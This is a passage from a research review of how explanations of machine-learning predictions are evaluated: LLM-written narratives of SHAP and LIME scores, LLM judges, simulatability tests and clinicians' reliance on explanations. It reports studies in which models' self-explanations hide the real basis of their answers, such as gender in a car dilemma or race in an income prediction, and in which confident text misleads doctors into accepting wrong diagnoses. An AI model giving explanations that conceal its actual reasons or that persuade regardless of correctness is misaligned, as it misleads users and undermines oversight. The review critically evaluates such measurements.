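Sample narratives made the texts more fluent but less accurate. Without samples, GPT-4o scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy and 2.47 for fluency. With one handwritten sample, accuracy fell to 3.29 and fluency rose to 3.62. Zytek and colleagues report that accuracy recovered to 3.8 when they added samples that the system had generated and the grader had approved. But their scores by dataset for these settings, which include a zero, average only 3.2, so the recovery is doubtful.

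Samples can also encourage bad explanations. One of their samples says that a child is less likely to pass a class partly because "male students tend to be more likely to fail". A SHAP score for one child's prediction does not support that general claim about boys.

### Does it matter whether the scores come from SHAP or LIME?

Lukassen and colleagues varied each part of the process to find out which affects the quality of the text. They used four forecasting models, three language models and eight ways of writing the prompt, and supplied SHAP scores, LIME scores or no scores. After they excluded combinations that made no sense, they had 660 explanations of electricity forecasts. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, graded every text from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with no human evaluators.

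| | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP scores supplied | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME scores supplied | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| No scores supplied | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.78 | 4.66 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.28 | 4.29 |
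| Written by Llama 3 8B | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.99 | 3.90 |

(The first three rows exclude SARIMAX, a classical statistical model for which the study computed no SHAP or LIME scores.)

SHAP and LIME did not differ significantly on any criterion. Supplying scores, rather than none, significantly affected only the grades for relevance to experts, where it accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The choice of language model accounted for about 50 per cent.

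DeepSeek-R1's first place is uncertain because it was also one of the two judges, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' grades to reduce this bias, but averaging does not remove it. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B is better evidence that the choice of language model affects the quality of the text, although the other judge, GPT-4, comes from the same company as GPT-4o. All 660 texts explain forecasts for the same three weeks in one household, so small effects could easily differ with other data.

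The judges assessed how well each text represented the information in the prompt, but nobody tested whether that information was true of the forecasting model. The tie between SHAP and LIME therefore does not show that the two methods explain the forecasts equally well. The judges barely penalised texts written without attribution scores, which still got 4.49 for accuracy even though the language model could only guess what drove the forecasts.

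### Can language models judge explanations?

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-5.4, in *XAI-ARENA*. It rated explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other methods from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The explanations were mostly lists of scores and similar outputs rather than narratives, so the results apply only indirectly to prose.

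To compare the judge with people, the researchers had 48 participants rate explanations of one telephone customer's case. Across 32 average ratings (four text-only explanations, each rated on eight qualities), the rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and the participants was 0.69. Some of this agreement may exist only because both rated clarity higher than, say, transparency, whereas a user choosing between explanations needs the judge to rank them correctly on a single quality. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but these figures are weak evidence because each is based on only four explanations.

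To check faithfulness, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings with the results of a deletion test similar to comprehensiveness. The ratings should have risen with the test results if the judge could recognise faithful scores, but the correlation was −0.13. The ratings correlated strongly with the scores' stability, at up to 0.75, but the researchers note that this may only be because SHAP was rated higher than LIME and was also more stable.

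GPT-5.4's prompt also named the method that had produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been rating SHAP's reputation, as some of the people in Krishna and colleagues' study seem to have done. It never ran the model being explained, so it had little other evidence on which to base its ratings. A language model can help to screen explanations for clarity, but its ratings are poor evidence of faithfulness.

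### Wrong prose and wrong scores

Prose based on attribution scores can misreport them, as when a language model reverses a sign or adds a cause. It can also report the scores correctly when they misrepresent the model. Comparing the text with the scores can catch only the first kind of error. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects faithfulness to the model only if the SHAP table is itself faithful.

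In the "not bad" example, LIME's score for "bad" was 0.37 or 0.05, depending on the kernel width. A language model could report either score correctly, and both texts would pass every check, even though they would give different scores for the same classifier and review. Neither text would mention the interaction with "not", which the scores leave out, or the kernel width, which the reader would have no reason to ask about.

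Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, measured the two kinds of error separately in a related task. They gave language models 28 facts about a shopper and a grocery item, such as how often the shopper bought it. Each model had to estimate whether the shopper would buy the item again, name the three most important facts and write an explanation. Across 3,599 explanations, 99.6 per cent of the numbers matched the facts supplied. The explanations left out about a quarter of the kinds of evidence that the model had cited, but they rarely added new ones.

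To test whether the chosen facts mattered, Cao and colleagues replaced them with typical values and measured how much worse a separately trained model ranked the items. On the dataset used for the text check, replacing GPT-4o's choices worsened a tree-based model's ranking about as much as replacing SHAP's. On a second grocery dataset, replacing SHAP's choices lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.084, while replacing GPT-4o's raised it by 0.032. GPT-4o had evidently chosen facts that did not help the tree-based model rank the items. The test covered only 100 shoppers per dataset and doesn't show what GPT-4o relied on, but it does show that an accurately worded explanation can still cite poorly chosen evidence.

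A bank that sends customers such explanations therefore needs two checks. It can check automatically that each text matches the scores, but to test the scores themselves it has to run the model, for example after changing the feature that the text gives as the main reason. If the text is written from a template, the first check is almost unnecessary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown language models to be better than templates when the evidence is already in a table.

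## Whether explanations help readers predict and judge a model

A model's simulatability is how well an observer can predict its outputs. For example, a customer who reads why a bank's model rejected her loan may want to know what it would decide if she earned more or borrowed less. If the explanation helps her predict this correctly, she has learned something about the model. Unlike comprehensiveness, sufficiency and CC-SHAP, a test of simulatability needs only a reader, so researchers can use it for both attributions and natural-language explanations.

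In a forward simulation test, the observer studies some explained examples and then predicts the model's outputs for new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, the observer sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

Suppose a reader knows that the original classifier labels "The film was not bad" positive, and has to predict its label for "The film was bad". Using the Shapley values, she would start from 0.5, add 0.05 for "bad" and predict "positive", but the classifier returns 0.2, which is negative. Using LIME, she would add the score of 0.26 for "bad" to the constant of 0.03, get 0.29 and correctly predict "negative". The sentence "'Not' reverses 'bad'" would also lead her to predict "negative". The second classifier adds a fixed amount for each word and returns 0.55 for "The film was bad". For that classifier, the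 Shapley values would lead her to the correct prediction, "positive", while the sentence would lead her to the wrong one.

The test can therefore expose a plausible written explanation that is false of the model. But anyone who knows English would guess without reading an explanation that "The film was bad" is negative, so a fair test has to measure how much better people predict the model's output with the explanation than without it.

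### LIME on text and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020) were the first to include this comparison, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They ran both kinds of test on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified short excerpts from film reviews, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

They compared LIME with four other methods, none of which explains a prediction in sentences. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows a similar example from the training data. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines LIME with the other three.

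Participants predicted the network's outputs without explanations, then read explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the forward test, the explained examples were different from the test inputs. A LIME explanation of a test input would give away the answer, because it includes the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, which kept participants from doing well by giving the correct label instead of the network's.

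The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Film reviews (62.7% without explanations) | Census records (70.7% without explanations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

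Of the ten results, only LIME's gain on the census records was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons. The interval for LIME's effect on text runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11, which is too wide to show that LIME is useless there.

A likely reason LIME would work better on tables is that every census record has the same columns, so a reader who learns that education matters for one person can apply this to the next. The words in one film review mostly don't appear in another. The study did not test this explanation. LIME had helped crowd workers choose the better of two text classifiers in 2016, but they only needed to spot one flaw, such as reliance on the word "Posting".

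One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how a LIME explanation of text can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It classified the sentence as negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME's constant term was 0.91, and each of its five words had a score below 0.04 in absolute value. A reader would conclude that no word mattered much and that the prediction would stay positive. After participants had read explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

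Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. On the census records, they gave the composite method 5.10, second only to LIME's 5.36, although it improved their predictions by only 0.3 points. Across the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated higher. The data do not rule out a small link, but high ratings, including those that language models gave to verbalised scores, are poor evidence that a reader can now predict the model.

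### Normalised simulatability gain

Testing people is slow, and 32 students can't read thousands of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used language models as the observers instead. They studied the self-explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in January 2026. Their test has four steps:

1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
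2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset. In the tabular datasets, at most two features differ.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees both questions and the answer to the original one. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

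The counterfactual inputs in the tabular datasets are real records, so they avoid the strange sentences that random insertions produce. The 7,000 pairs of questions are split equally among seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving a company, incomes, bank marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Templates turn each table row into a short description.

If A is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and B their accuracy with it, then

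normalised simulatability gain = (B − A) / (1 − A)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a gain of about 35 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over five predictors.

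| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

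Self-explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend between size and helpfulness. The short explanations written for users, about 135 words on average, helped more than the Qwen models' full reasoning, which was over five times as long.

The gains behind these averages varied widely by subject. The gain was 42.8 per cent on diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on the self-driving-car dilemmas, where explanations from one of the Gemma models made predictions considerably worse (−30.4 per cent). Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes and found gains of 9.4 and 2.9 per cent. The averages therefore mostly reflect routine judgements about patients, employees and customers. Self-explanations helped much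 less on the moral and social questions, where Matton and colleagues had found that models' explanations concealed the effects of wealth and gender.

#### The pedestrian example

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. The researchers then swapped only the genders. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, and its explanation did not give gender as a reason. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question, after invoking a principle against actively causing harm.

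Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in about 5 to 15 per cent of cases. The predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too, so this doesn't show that it caused their errors. Some errors also occur because a model answers inconsistently. But the researchers estimated that someone who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8 per cent, more than twice the 35.6 per cent reached with its explanations. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall.

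In the income questions, explanations were misleading more often than usual when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Hidden reliance on gender was therefore not typical of the misleading cases. This is reassuring about the average explanation, but individual explanations can still omit attributes that affect the prediction. In another of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman earned over $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. The prediction changed to "no" when she was described as Black instead of white and divorced instead of never married, though the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

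### Do models know something special about themselves?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-explanations help predictors only because they list sensible reasons that any competent model could have written. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference, in points |
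| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded figures. The advantage of a model's own explanation was statistically clear in every family, and one case shows how it can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than two years, and Claude stressed her low pay for someone with a degree. When the researchers changed her record to show a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when given that model's own explanation, but got it wrong when given the other model's explanation.

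Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge, which may be too strong. A model that associates short tenure with leaving will tend to predict leaving when tenure is short and to mention tenure in its explanation, and it can do both without inspecting its own computation.

The advantage is also small beside the total. The other models' explanations delivered between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was available from a model that had no access to the one under study. (Some of those explanations may have been true of both models, since they often have similar reasons.)

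Part of the gain also came from correcting a common error: without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that a changed question would change the answer. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, made this error in 35.4 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2 per cent with explanations. The two strongest predictors made it less often even without explanations, which raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A predictor that always predicts the same answer would be a useful further baseline.

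### No contest with LIME or SHAP

Mayne and colleagues cite LIME and SHAP as earlier methods for predicting a model's behaviour near one input, but don't use them as a baseline in either the main experiments or the appendices. The study therefore doesn't show that prose explains these models better than attribution scores would.

The models also had to list their "most important factors", and the predictors saw this list below the explanation, so the study did not test prose alone. Some of the gain may have come from the list, which resembles a highlight more than a paragraph.

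These results are hard to compare with Hase and Bansal's, even though both studies used the same kind of census data. People made the predictions in Hase and Bansal's study, while language models made them in the other, and the models they had to predict were entirely different. LIME's rise of 11.3 points from 70.7 per cent would be a normalised gain of about 38 per cent, slightly above the best result for self-explanations, but LIME's figure has a very wide margin of error. A reliable comparison would require giving the same observers LIME scores for some of a model's answers and self-explanations for others.

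### People gain more confidence than accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested self-explanations on people as well as on language models. Their 28 participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car was followed by one about a sports car. Participants then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

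Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing each question a second time, but the increase is still far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as consistent, but for people it was roughly zero on the three sets of follow-up questions that language models had written freely, and it never exceeded 6 points.

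Language models given the same task improved much more, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These judges could decline to guess, whereas the human participants had to guess every time. Before seeing explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5 per cent on one type of yes/no question, which is worse than chance, so its refusals probably counted as errors. Much of its improvement may therefore have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, the judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60 per cent of the time, so the gains Mayne and colleagues measured with language models may not be as large for human readers.

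The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the follow-up question tested directly. It helped little when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned, and sometimes a convincing detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant, for example, noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded from this that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger.

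### Clinicians with text, saliency maps or both

People often use explanations to decide whether to accept a model's advice, which is a different task from predicting what the model will do next. They can accept bad advice (over-reliance) or reject good advice (under-reliance).

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. A saliency map is a feature attribution that marks the regions of an image that contributed to the prediction. The maps were made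 with GradCAM, which had passed the randomisation tests described earlier.

The same image classifier made all the suggestions, although the participants believed they were using four different AI systems. The researchers selected cases so that the classifier was right in 70 per cent of them. Three radiologists rated, from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. These ratings do not measure faithfulness. A text explanation can correctly describe a shadow in the lower left lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease.

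Written explanations on their own led to significant over-reliance. Adding a saliency map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful type of explanation overall. The effect also depended on whether good explanations accompanied good advice, as four of the cases illustrate:

| AI's suggestion | Suggestion was | Radiologists' rating of the explanations | Effect on participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
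| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | wrong | low | The explanations helped them notice the error |
| Aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) | right | low | They did worse than with no explanation |
| Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | wrong | high | The explanations misled them into agreeing |
| Pneumonia | right | high | They did well, especially with text |

Improving explanations without improving the diagnoses could therefore do harm, because a better explanation of a wrong diagnosis makes the error harder to see. It is unclear how often this would happen in a hospital, since Kayser and colleagues deliberately included explanations of every quality, and a system in ordinary use would produce a different mix.

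### Why persuasive prose can worsen decisions

An explanation improves decisions if it makes people more willing to accept correct advice than incorrect advice. An explanation that is equally persuasive in both cases doesn't help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and can make their decisions worse overall.

Suppose an AI system is right about 70 of 100 X-rays. Without explanations, doctors accept 63 of the 70 right suggestions and reject 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so they judge 81 correctly. With persuasive text explanations, they accept 67 of the right suggestions but reject only 9 of the wrong ones, so they judge 76 correctly. Because the doctors already accepted most of the right suggestions, most of the additional ones they could be persuaded to accept were wrong.

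In Kayser and colleagues' study, the text generator received the classifier's diagnosis and wrote the evidence for it. It had learned to write from radiologists' reports, including how they express certainty, so its text could sound as assured for a wrong diagnosis as for a correct one. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research that calls this "adversarial helpfulness". Longer explanations may make the problem worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

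A saliency map is less persuasive by itself because the doctor has to work out why a region might matter. When it is combined with text, the doctor can also check one against the other. If the text describes fluid at the base of the right lung and the map highlights the left shoulder, one of them must be wrong, and the doctor has a reason to look again. This check is probably why the combination reduced over-reliance, although the average results can't confirm it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compares highlights with written explanations for people evaluating tutors' feedback, cites earlier research that found people question an AI's decision more when its visual and textual explanations conflict. The check fails when the map and the text share a mistake, which can easily happen if both come from the same network.

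Highlights may also be easier to use. *AI Knows Best?* cites earlier work in which highlights within the question reduced mental effort and helped people judge whether the AI was right. It adds that people with little expertise in a task are more likely to rely too much on the AI, so the readers who most need a plain-language explanation may also be the least able to reject a bad one.

Written explanations don't always cause over-reliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interfaces for high-stakes decisions, found that they slightly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, though the improvement was not significant. Visual explanations also produced a slight improvement. Displaying the AI's confidence, which the study tested separately, produced a significant one.

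The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supportive explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that a distrustful reader will examine the text more critically and reject good advice less often. This is sensible if the system can detect distrust, but the explanation would still support the AI's answer even when it is wrong.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes helping users understand how reliable the system is from getting them to consider the evidence themselves. Considering the evidence takes more effort, but it works even when the explanation is unfaithful. A fact-checker who opens the source can see whether it supports the claim, and a doctor who knows which part of the lung the explanation refers to can look there before accepting the diagnosis.
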